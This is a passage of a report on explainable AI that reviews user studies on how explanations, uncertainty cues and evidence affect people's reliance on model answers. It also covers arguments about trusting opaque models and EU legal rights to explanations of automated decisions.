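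Another 179 people saw explanations of different lengths. The long ones had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. The shortest kind gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am not sure". Longer explanations made readers more confident but didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The AUC for telling them apart was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the shortest kind.

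The wording of the statement mattered a great deal. Readers were less confident after "I am not sure" than after "I am somewhat sure", and less confident after that than after "I am sure". The researchers then selected the responses in which the wording happened to match the model's real confidence. In this subset, readers' estimates were better calibrated and separated right from wrong answers better. (Nobody actually used a system that worked this way, so this is a simulation.)

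Even so, readers' final answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate. Most readers knew too little about the subjects to improve on the model. They agreed with it 82% of the time, and when they chose a different answer, they were right in 33% of cases, while the model was right in 39% of the same cases. Knowing that a model is unsure is useful mainly to readers who can then consult another source.

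Other studies of expressed uncertainty have had mixed results. *PaperTrail* (2026) cites two laboratory studies in which uncertainty cues reduced overreliance or helped people catch errors. It also cites one in which marking uncertain words, or withholding the direct answer, reduced overreliance but often slowed people down and did not consistently improve their reliance overall. One possible reason is that such cues also make people doubt correct answers.

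### Arguments for an answer and against it

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, compared how different kinds of explanation worked for people who mostly could not work out the answers themselves. They showed each of 125 high school graduates eight science and mathematics problems from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam, with answers by DeepSeek-R1, four right and four wrong. Participants earned 25 cents each time they correctly judged whether an answer was right or wrong.

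The study divided participants into five groups of 25. One group saw only the model's answer. Each of the other four also saw either the model's full reasoning, a summary of that reasoning, an argument for the answer, or arguments both for and against it. Other models wrote the summaries and arguments afterwards. In this study, false trust is the share of wrong answers among those a reader judged right. Someone who accepted answers at random would score 50%.

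| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Judgments correct | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% | 47.3% |
| Full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% | 41.9% |
| Summary of reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% | 43.6% |
| Argument for | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% | 40.9% |

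Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning and one-sided arguments increase false trust, and that only two-sided arguments help people distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Their figures don't support this very well. By their measure, false trust was highest when people saw only the answer. The gap between how often people accepted right answers and how often they accepted wrong ones was 6 points in that group, compared with 21 points both for people who saw the full reasoning and for those who saw two-sided arguments.

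Showing people the full reasoning and showing them both sides seem to have worked differently. Both groups accepted more right answers, but people who saw the full reasoning accepted about as many wrong ones as before, while people who saw both sides accepted fewer. Showing both sides is therefore preferable if accepting a wrong answer is worse than rejecting a right one. The one-sided argument raised acceptance of wrong answers too, so it came closest to pure persuasion.

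All this is tentative because each group judged only about 100 wrong answers and the main text reports no significance tests. By a rough calculation, two groups could differ by up to 14 points by chance, and the largest difference in that column is 11.

Before seeing each answer, participants also said how well they knew the problem. The table gives the share of correct judgments, followed by false trust.

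| What participants saw | "I know the answer" | Might solve it with more time | Cannot solve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 80.0% / 29.2% | 47.4% / 51.0% | 46.7% / 54.3% |
| Full reasoning | 63.6% / 33.3% | 61.7% / 41.3% | 58.9% / 43.9% |
| Summary of reasoning | 79.2% / 21.4% | 51.8% / 44.9% | 57.0% / 48.1% |
| Argument for | 76.9% / 33.3% | 61.0% / 37.3% | 51.2% / 53.6% |
| Arguments for and against | 61.5% / 28.6% | 64.0% / 35.7% | 56.7% / 45.9% |

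People who already knew the answer did best with no explanation, presumably because they could compare the model's answer with their own. This column probably contains few judgments, since the researchers chose problems that most participants couldn't solve. People who had some idea of how to proceed did best with the two-sided arguments, perhaps because they could follow an objection and judge whether it was sound. People who couldn't solve the problem did slightly better with the full reasoning than with the two-sided arguments, but they scored no higher than 59% in any condition.

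Participants rated the one-sided argument, which a different model had written afterwards, helpful for understanding how the AI reached its answer in 83.0% of cases, compared with 56.5% for the full reasoning. When they found the full reasoning helpful, they accepted 86.7% of the answers and judged 55.8% correctly. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted 35.6% and judged 66.7% correctly. The published rates imply that about 56% of the answers with unhelpful reasoning were wrong, compared with about 45% of the others, so reasoning that readers find unhelpful may be a weak sign that the answer is wrong.

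### Explanations that let a reader verify the answer

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that most explanations disappoint because an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer. This fits the finding that people check when checking takes little effort.

Suppose someone asks a language model where Albert Einstein was born, and it answers Munich. It explains that his family lived in Munich, that his father and uncle founded an electrical company there, and that he grew up in the city. These statements are true and consistent, but Einstein was born elsewhere and moved to Munich as a baby. A reader could therefore check every statement in the explanation and still accept the wrong answer.

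Suppose the model instead shows her an encyclopedia passage stating that Einstein was born in Ulm on 14 March 1879 and that the family moved to Munich in 1880. If she trusts the encyclopedia, she can reject "Munich" in a few seconds without trusting the model or knowing anything else about Einstein. The same passage would have confirmed "Ulm" if the model had given that answer.

It doesn't matter whether the passage played any part in producing the answer. Fok and Weld accept that a faithful explanation may help a person learn over time what an AI can do, but they consider verification more important for a single decision.

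They support their argument with a table of 29 results from earlier experiments. They judge that the explanation let people verify the AI's answer in five of these, and in all five the person and the AI together did better than either alone. The two together also did better in three of the 24 results where they judge that the explanation did not allow this, but people might have done as well in those three with just the AI's answer and confidence score.

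This pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations after the results were known. Their table includes two studies of multiple-choice questions about long texts, both with written rationales. They classify the rationales as verifiable in the study that succeeded, where people could interact with the AI, and as unverifiable in the one that failed. Those labels may be correct, but the results could have influenced them, so later experiments are a fairer test.

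The theory also predicts that a case for one option won't be enough when the question is which option is best. Fok and Weld imagine a maze with three exits, where the AI has to name the nearest. A route to one exit proves that the exit is reachable, but not that it is nearest. They conjecture that showing the shortest route to each exit would help. Arguments for and against an answer are appealing for a similar reason, because they show the reader something of the alternative. But a written objection is less conclusive than a measured route, and a model can write a plausible objection to a right answer. Bansal and colleagues showed people the case for an AI's second choice as well as its first, but this didn't make them more accurate than showing them the confidence score did.

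### Sources and visible contradictions

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested ordinary explanations and clickable sources separately. They first watched 16 people think aloud as they answered questions with ChatGPT. The participants treated contradictions in a response as a sign of unreliability and looked for sources to check its details.

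In the main experiment, 308 people answered difficult factual questions with help from "Theta", a fictional model whose responses the researchers had prepared with ChatGPT and Perplexity AI. Theta's answers were right or wrong, and came with or without an explanation and with or without links to sources. Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. Sources also made people rely more on right answers, though less strongly than explanations did, and less on wrong ones.

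The verification argument predicts this result, but few participants seem to have done much verifying. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) point out in *Show me the evidence* that participants clicked on a source only 22% to 28% of the time. If those who didn't click had taken the links as a sign of credibility, they should have relied more on wrong answers. Perhaps the minority who clicked were enough to lower average reliance on wrong answers, or perhaps the links encouraged people to think more carefully.

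The researchers had also vetted the sources, according to Warren and colleagues. Links in everyday use are less dependable. Kim and colleagues cite an evaluation which found that search engines built on language models often gave inaccurate sources and unsupported statements.

People also relied less on wrong answers when the explanations contradicted themselves than when the explanations were consistent or absent. A reader can notice a contradiction without outside knowledge, and it proves that at least one statement is false, though not which one. But only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained contradictions, and these had arisen naturally, so those questions may have differed in other ways. A model that contradicts itself less often would give readers fewer such warnings, and its remaining errors could be harder to notice.

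### Evidence on the same page

Warren and colleagues had 208 crowd workers use an AI fact-checker that labelled eight claims true or false and gave a certainty score. Half of its verdicts were wrong. One group read an explanation of the verdict, another read an explanation of why the AI was more or less certain, and a third saw only the verdict and the score. To make checking easier, everyone could click to open two evidence documents on the same page. For each claim, participants chose between using the AI's verdict and doing more research.

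About 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim, and three opened none. Participants used the AI's verdict 73.4% of the time when it was right and 35.7% of the time when it was wrong. Neither explaining the verdict nor explaining the uncertainty significantly changed these rates. Participants used wrong verdicts 39.5% of the time with an explanation of the verdict, 32.1% with an explanation of the uncertainty and 35.5% with neither.

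Explanations did not increase overreliance in this experiment, although they had in Kim and colleagues' experiment. Both kinds of explanation referred to particular passages in the evidence, so readers could check the explanations against those passages and see where the AI had misread something. But every group had access to the evidence, so the experiment can't show how much that access helped. Participants also lost nothing by doing more research, which made scepticism easier for them than it would be for a journalist with a deadline.

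People partly used the explanations in place of reading the documents. In the group without explanations, 83% opened all the documents, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups with them. People named the evidence as a basis for 67.8% of their decisions, more than any other kind of information.

People who trusted the AI more tended to use its explanations more (a correlation of 0.26) and the evidence less (−0.29). One participant wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". The correlations are weak, with trust accounting for only about 7% or 8% of the differences between people. Participants also rated their trust after the task, so the influence may run the other way, with people losing trust because they had read the evidence and found mistakes. (Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, reprints this study, so the thesis isn't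 a second confirmation.)

*Critical or Compliant?* (2025) cites research in which people with favourable attitudes to AI relied too much on it. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026), 77 people worked on three tasks with a language model whose responses contained planted misinformation. Those who avoided the misinformation tended to read the task carefully at the start, verify the response and then work more independently. Those who fell for it kept returning to the response. This doesn't prove that checking protected the first group, because more knowledgeable people may also check more.

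One of the fact-checking claims shows how a genuine quotation can mislead. A widely shared image attributed to a professor the claim that a windmill might never generate as much energy as it took to build. The original sentence was about poorly placed windmills, and it continued that "a good wind site could generate it in three years or less". A model that quoted only the first half would lead a reader to the wrong conclusion, even though the quoted words were real. Warren and colleagues warn that such selective quotation could be very persuasive, especially when the documents are too long to read in full.

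### Quiz players and the clues in a question

*AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied participants who knew much more about their subject. The researchers organised two quiz tournaments in which 23 experienced trivia players worked in teams with 16 AI agents built by other people. For part of each game, a team agreed on its own answer, saw answers from two agents with confidence scores and explanations, and then gave a final answer.

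In one question, players had to name the element halfway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table. The team answered nitrogen. One agent agreed, with 87% confidence, and the other answered carbon, with 93%. The wrong answer had the higher score, but a player could check the explanations by counting. Boron is element 5 and fluorine is element 9, so the answer is element 7, nitrogen.

Teams were right 42.8% of the time before they saw the agents' answers and 81.7% afterwards. Someone who always knew which of the two agents to follow would have been right 77.6% of the time, so the teams must have correctly answered some questions that both agents got wrong. Teams abandoned wrong answers 12% more often when an explanation cited specific clues from the question. This fits the verification argument, because a player who knows the subject can check whether an answer matches a clue.

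The study observed this difference without experimentally varying the explanations, so agents that cited clues may also have been better in other ways. Explanations also played only a small part in the teams' success. One of the researchers used video recordings to note what teams relied on when they revised their answers: agreement between the agents in 54.8% of decisions, the team's own knowledge in 35.0% and an explanation in 4.4%. When teams relied on confidence scores, they were right about half the time.

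Players could also be misled by explanations that only appeared to offer evidence. Gor and colleagues found that explanations accompanying right answers tended to reason coherently and show a good understanding of the question, while players favoured explanations that contained quotation marks or resembled the question's wording. Grounding in evidence was the only feature among the six best predictors of both right answers and players' choices. The researchers caution that experts in medical diagnosis and legal review may behave differently because they face different pressures.

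### When the reader can't check

For many questions, no passage or clue will settle the matter. Fok and Weld give the example of predicting whether someone will commit another crime, which depends partly on things nobody knows yet. An explanation might expose an obvious flaw in the AI's reasoning, but it can't confirm the prediction.

They also think the usual definition of overreliance, following the AI when it is wrong, is unfair to people in such cases. For example, an AI might recommend approving two loan applications that are identical on paper. One borrower repays and the other defaults. By the usual definition, the bank clerk should have accepted the first recommendation and rejected the second, although she had no way to tell the applications apart.

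Fok and Weld would ask whether a person relied on whoever was more likely to be right, herself or the AI, given what she could know at the time. By this standard, a student who can't solve an exam problem may be sensible to submit an AI's answer that has only a 50% chance of being right, as long as a wrong answer loses no more marks than a blank one. She still needs some idea of how often the AI is right on similar problems, which she can't learn from a well-written explanation of a single answer.

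## Whether trust needs explanation at all

Patients rely on medicines that nobody fully understands. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for decades before researchers worked out its mechanism, and researchers are still uncertain why lithium stabilises mood. Trials and long experience have shown that both drugs work. If such evidence is enough to justify trusting a drug, it may be enough to justify trusting a learned model, and users could stop asking for explanations that often fail to help them.

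### When a track record is enough

People who defend opaque models in medicine reason roughly as follows:

1. Doctors can establish that a treatment works without knowing why it works.
2. Theories about why a treatment should work are often wrong.
3. Patients are therefore safer when doctors put test results ahead of theories.
4. The same is true of diagnoses and predictions, so doctors should prefer an accurate opaque model to a less accurate one that they can follow.

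The second premise has plenty of support. Surgeons used to treat breast cancer by removing as much tissue as possible, on the theory that this made the cancer less likely to return, until a series of trials showed the theory was false. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer took beta-carotene and retinol to try to prevent it. The researchers stopped the trial early because these people developed more cancer than the comparison group.

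Defenders of this view also argue that the pneumonia model was right about which patients, including those with asthma, were likely to die under the usual care, and wrong only about who could safely go without that care. Their remedy is to test a model for one stated use and keep to that use, just as regulators approve a drug for particular conditions. That seems right, but people noticed the mismatch between the model's predictions and its intended use by reading the model.

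Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, give the argument a philosophical basis called computational reliabilism. If a program calculates chemotherapy doses and its results are trustworthy most of the time, a doctor is justified in believing the next one, even if nobody can follow the calculation. They accept four kinds of evidence that a program is reliable:

- Developers have compared its results with known solutions and with experimental data.
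- Its results reflect the problem itself and not some quirk of the model.
- It has a history of successes and failures in use.
- Experts in the field have evaluated it.

They argue that an explanation can't replace this evidence, because the tool that produces the explanation is usually another program, and the doctor needs a reason to believe that program too. But they would count transparency as one more sign of reliability.

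They also distinguish between believing a result and acting on it. Suppose a reliable program reports that a premature baby has an increased risk of sepsis, a life-threatening infection. One doctor gives antibiotics immediately to be safe. Another waits for symptoms, also to be safe, because antibiotics have side effects. Both believe the program, so evidence of its reliability cannot settle which of them is right.

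The main weakness of a track record is that it is an average, and because of the reference class problem, we can't tell from the average alone which cases it covers. Durán and Jongsma themselves give the example of Watson for Oncology, an IBM program that recommended cancer treatments. Its reliability differed between Memorial Sloan Kettering in New York and the Rigshospitalet in Copenhagen. A doctor in a third city would need to know which of the two hospitals hers resembled.

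Knowing how something works can help predict how it will behave in conditions where it hasn't been tested. If a doctor knows that the kidneys clear a drug from the body, she can give less of it to a patient with failing kidneys, even if the trials excluded such patients. A hospital that knows a network relies on chest drains can predict that its good record won't carry over to untreated patients. Testing the network on untreated patients would be more direct, but somebody has to think of it first. A track record can be enough while conditions stay as they were in testing, but it is a poor guide to whether they have changed.

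Critics of the track-record view also point out that a diagnosis helps a patient only if somebody acts on it. Suppose a doctor working alone is right 80% of the time. An opaque model is right 92% of the time, but she follows it in only half of her cases, chosen without regard to whether it is right. Her accuracy rises to 86%. If she instead had an interpretable model that was right 90% of the time, and followed it in four-fifths of her cases, her accuracy would rise to 88%. The less accurate model helps more here only because the example assumes that she follows it more often. In Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' experiments, people who saw a simple formula did not follow it more closely than people who saw an opaque model.

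### When explanations give false comfort

Another argument against explanation is that it does harm. The explanations available for complex models are partial or inaccurate, people fill the gaps with what they expect to find, and they then trust the model more without having a better reason to.

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argued in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021) that current explanation methods can't reassure a doctor about the result for one patient, and that thorough testing is a better safeguard. Ghassemi also co-wrote *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* with many other researchers, so the two papers are not fully independent.

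Afroogh and colleagues give the example of a radiologist who has found a lesion on a mammogram and must decide whether to order a biopsy. Even an excellent heat map would only highlight the lesion she has already found. They also cite a study in which GPT-4 labelled news as reliable or unreliable, and 25% of its explanations gave incorrect reasons for correct labels. A reader who checked only the reasons would have rejected some correct labels.

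They go further and argue that explaining a black box is self-defeating. An explanation that captured the whole calculation would be too complicated for users, and a simple one would leave things out or get them wrong. They turn this into a formal paradox about the many methods that explain one model with a second, simpler one. If the second model matches the first completely, the first was never a black box and needed no explaining. If it doesn't, people need a third model to explain how the two are related, then a fourth, and so on.

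This regress is less serious than it looks. A developer can run both models on the same cases and count how often they agree, without a third model. An incomplete explanation can be useful if the user knows what is missing, just as a street map is useful although it leaves out most of the city. And some explanations, such as counterfactuals, don't use a second model.

The paper's practical proposals don't depend on the paradox. Afroogh and colleagues want four things in place of explanations for users:

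- Interactive AI would involve specialists throughout development as well as in checking outputs. Expert panels would certify systems for particular fields, and audits would track their accuracy in different settings.
- AI epistemology would study when a claim generated by AI counts as knowledge and what evidence it needs.
- User-sensible AI would reach each group of users through suitable professionals, such as doctors for patients and child development specialists for children.
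- Model-centred interpretability would let developers keep analysing how models work, without presenting the results as explanations of the real world.

They consider the objection that experts could check the explanations too, and reply that an expert's approval can't make an unfaithful explanation faithful. They are right, because a radiologist who approves a heat map can confirm only that it looks plausible.

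Of the four proposals, interactive AI bears most directly on whether a user should rely on an output. It could mean that experts certify a system after testing a sample of its outputs, or that they check every output. If they test only a sample, the certificate is another measure of average accuracy, which doesn't show users which outputs are wrong. If they check every output, users learn which ones are wrong, but checking may take as long as doing the work without AI. For some outputs, such as a prediction that someone will commit another crime, no expert can check the answer in time.

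These objections are also limited in scope, because Afroogh and colleagues explicitly set aside models that people can follow from the start, such as those Rudin recommends. Their criticisms of post hoc methods don't apply to a short list of rules or to an encyclopedia passage that lets a reader check a language model's claim. These criticisms are good reasons to distrust most explanations that developers currently attach to neural networks, but not to conclude that no explanation could help.

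### Whether people meet the same standard

A third argument is that we ask more of machines than of people. According to Durán and Jongsma, Zerilli and colleagues (2019) reject the common assumptions that medical AI must be more transparent than human decision-makers normally are and that we can effectively inspect human decisions.

The second assumption is doubtful. Afroogh and colleagues describe people who say they chose a seat for its comfort or the lighting, when the real reason was their handedness. Clancey found that physicians often couldn't say why the rules they followed were correct. We still let physicians decide, and we hold them responsible for using equipment they don't fully understand, such as MRI scanners. If we accept this, the argument goes, it is inconsistent to reject a model because nobody can see how it reached its answer.

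But explanation is only one reason we trust a doctor, so we should check whether the other reasons also apply to a model.

A medical exam covers a small part of what a doctor needs to know, but a person who can answer its questions has usually learned much more in training, including how to notice that a patient is getting worse. A model may answer the same questions without any of those other skills, so its exam results are weaker evidence about skills the exam doesn't test.

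Doctors and models also differ in liability. A doctor can lose her licence for carelessness, which gives her a reason to look again at a case that worries her. A model can't be penalised. Its developer and the hospital may have to pay for its mistakes, which encourages them to test it well but doesn't make anyone look again at a particular output.

We also know how doctors tend to go wrong. Colleagues expect more slips at the end of a night shift and more trouble with rare diseases, and can supervise accordingly. A model may fail in ways that don't fit any pattern doctors know, as with the baseball bat caption. And if a thousand hospitals use the same model, they all share its blind spots, whereas a second doctor may catch what the first one missed.

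Zerilli and colleagues seem right that we shouldn't demand a view of a model's inner workings merely because it is a machine, since we manage without one for people. But a model may deserve less trust than a doctor with the same accuracy, because several of the things that support trust in the doctor are weaker or missing for the model. Asking more of the model is therefore not a double standard, though we need not ask for an explanation. A published account of the cases it gets wrong, or a rule that a person with something at stake must sign off on each result, would replace some of the missing support more directly than an explanation would.

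### Trust, reliance and contracts

Some philosophers would say that the discussion so far has been about reliance rather than trust. In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), Annette Baier held that we can be betrayed by someone we trust, but only disappointed by someone we merely rely on. Her example is Immanuel Kant, whose habits were so regular that his neighbours could use him as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed with him, but he wouldn't have let them down, because he had never undertaken to keep time for them.

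By Baier's standard, nobody can trust or distrust a fracture detector, because it has no goodwill towards patients and can't betray them. A patient can trust only the people behind it. This report uses "trust" more broadly. The choice of word makes little difference to a radiologist deciding whether to accept a result. Baier's distinction matters more after something has gone wrong and a patient wants to know who let her down, because by that standard only people can have done so, not the algorithm.

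Afroogh and colleagues reach a similar position with a different argument. They define reliance as dependence based on consistent performance, and argue that patients can rely on AI because they trust the professionals who have verified its outputs. Patients already take prescriptions on this basis. This works only if the professionals actually verify the outputs, and automation bias makes that less certain.

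Jacovi and colleagues (2021), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, keep the word "trust" for AI but define it as trust that a model will uphold a particular contract. This trust is warranted only if it results from the model's actual ability to uphold that contract. Trust that comes from a pleasant interface is unwarranted, even if the model works well.

Whether trust needs an explanation depends on what the developer promises, because different promises need different evidence. If a developer promises that a network will find 95% of hip fractures in adults on films from certain machines, a test on such films is the right evidence, and an explanation adds little. If the promise is that a lending model ignores the applicant's sex, accuracy tests can't establish it, but the developer can change the recorded sex on many applications and see whether any scores change. This test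 isn't enough if the promise is that the model doesn't infer sex from other facts, and somebody has to investigate what the model does with those facts.

A contract also has to state its conditions, and somebody has to notice when they no longer hold. Most such contracts concern average performance, so the network can fully meet its contract on fractures and still miss a particular patient's fracture. A contract about warnings would help that patient. For example, it could require the network to refer doubtful X-rays to a radiologist, and developers can test whether the network does this without explaining any of its outputs.

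### Explanations for people who want to contest a decision

All these arguments concern someone who chooses whether to rely on a model. An applicant turned down by a bank has no such choice, because the bank has already relied on its model. She wants to know whether she has grounds to object. She could still have a claim to an explanation even if explanations never improved anyone's reliance on AI.

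This is the basis of the EU Court of Justice's ruling in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025). A mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her as not creditworthy. The agency told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. It also sent her a score that showed very good credit standing, which was hard to reconcile with the refusal.

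An Austrian court found that the agency had broken the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. When the customer tried to enforce the ruling, another court asked the Court of Justice what the agency had to tell her.

The Court of Justice held in February 2025 that she has a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. This right is mainly meant to let people express their view of an automated decision and contest it, which they can't do properly without understanding the reasons for it. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that it could be appropriate to tell a person how far different data would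 have changed the result.

In this report's terms, the Court requires explanations that are both faithful and understandable, a combination that Afroogh and colleagues consider impossible for complex models. The Court's suggestion about different data is essentially a counterfactual, and counterfactuals can meet both requirements. If the customer learned that she would have passed with a different address, and the agency had an old address on file, she could ask for a correction. She could also contest the rule itself, but she wouldn't learn from the counterfactual whether people at that address default more often. To find that out, someone would have to look at other people's results.

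The customer also has to take the agency's word that its explanation is faithful. An expert appointed by the Austrian court thought she should receive, among other things, the formula and a list of scores calculated by the same rule over the six months before and after hers, so that she could check. This would have exposed other people's data and possibly trade secrets. Under the Court's ruling, an agency that objects on these grounds must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the customer may see. National law can't deny access as a rule whenever a trade secret is involved, as an Austrian provision did. The customer may never see the evidence, but the authority or court can check the explanation against it.

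This right under the GDPR covers decisions based solely on automated processing. In an earlier case, SCHUFA (2023), the Court held that a credit score can itself count as such a decision if a company draws strongly on it. A person may have no such right if an official decides their application by weighing a score along with many other factors.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers some of these cases. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86* summarises it as a right to clear and meaningful explanations of the role a high-risk AI system played in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on the person. The organisation that used the system must provide the explanation, using the developer's instructions to help. The right covers systems listed in Annex III. The leasing federation Leaseurope notes that systems that assess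 individuals' creditworthiness count as high-risk.

It is less clear when people can use this right. It was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, came into force a few days earlier. The law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that this law moved the obligations for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027. According to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*, the postponed requirements are those in Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so read literally, it may have applied since August 2026. However, the provisions that determine which systems are high-risk are in Section 1 of Chapter III. Until those apply, an organisation could argue that it has no high-risk system to explain.

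It is safer to assume that Article 86 will have little practical effect before December 2027. People refused a loan by a fully automated system can already demand an explanation under the GDPR, but those refused by a clerk who consulted a score among other things may have to wait until then.
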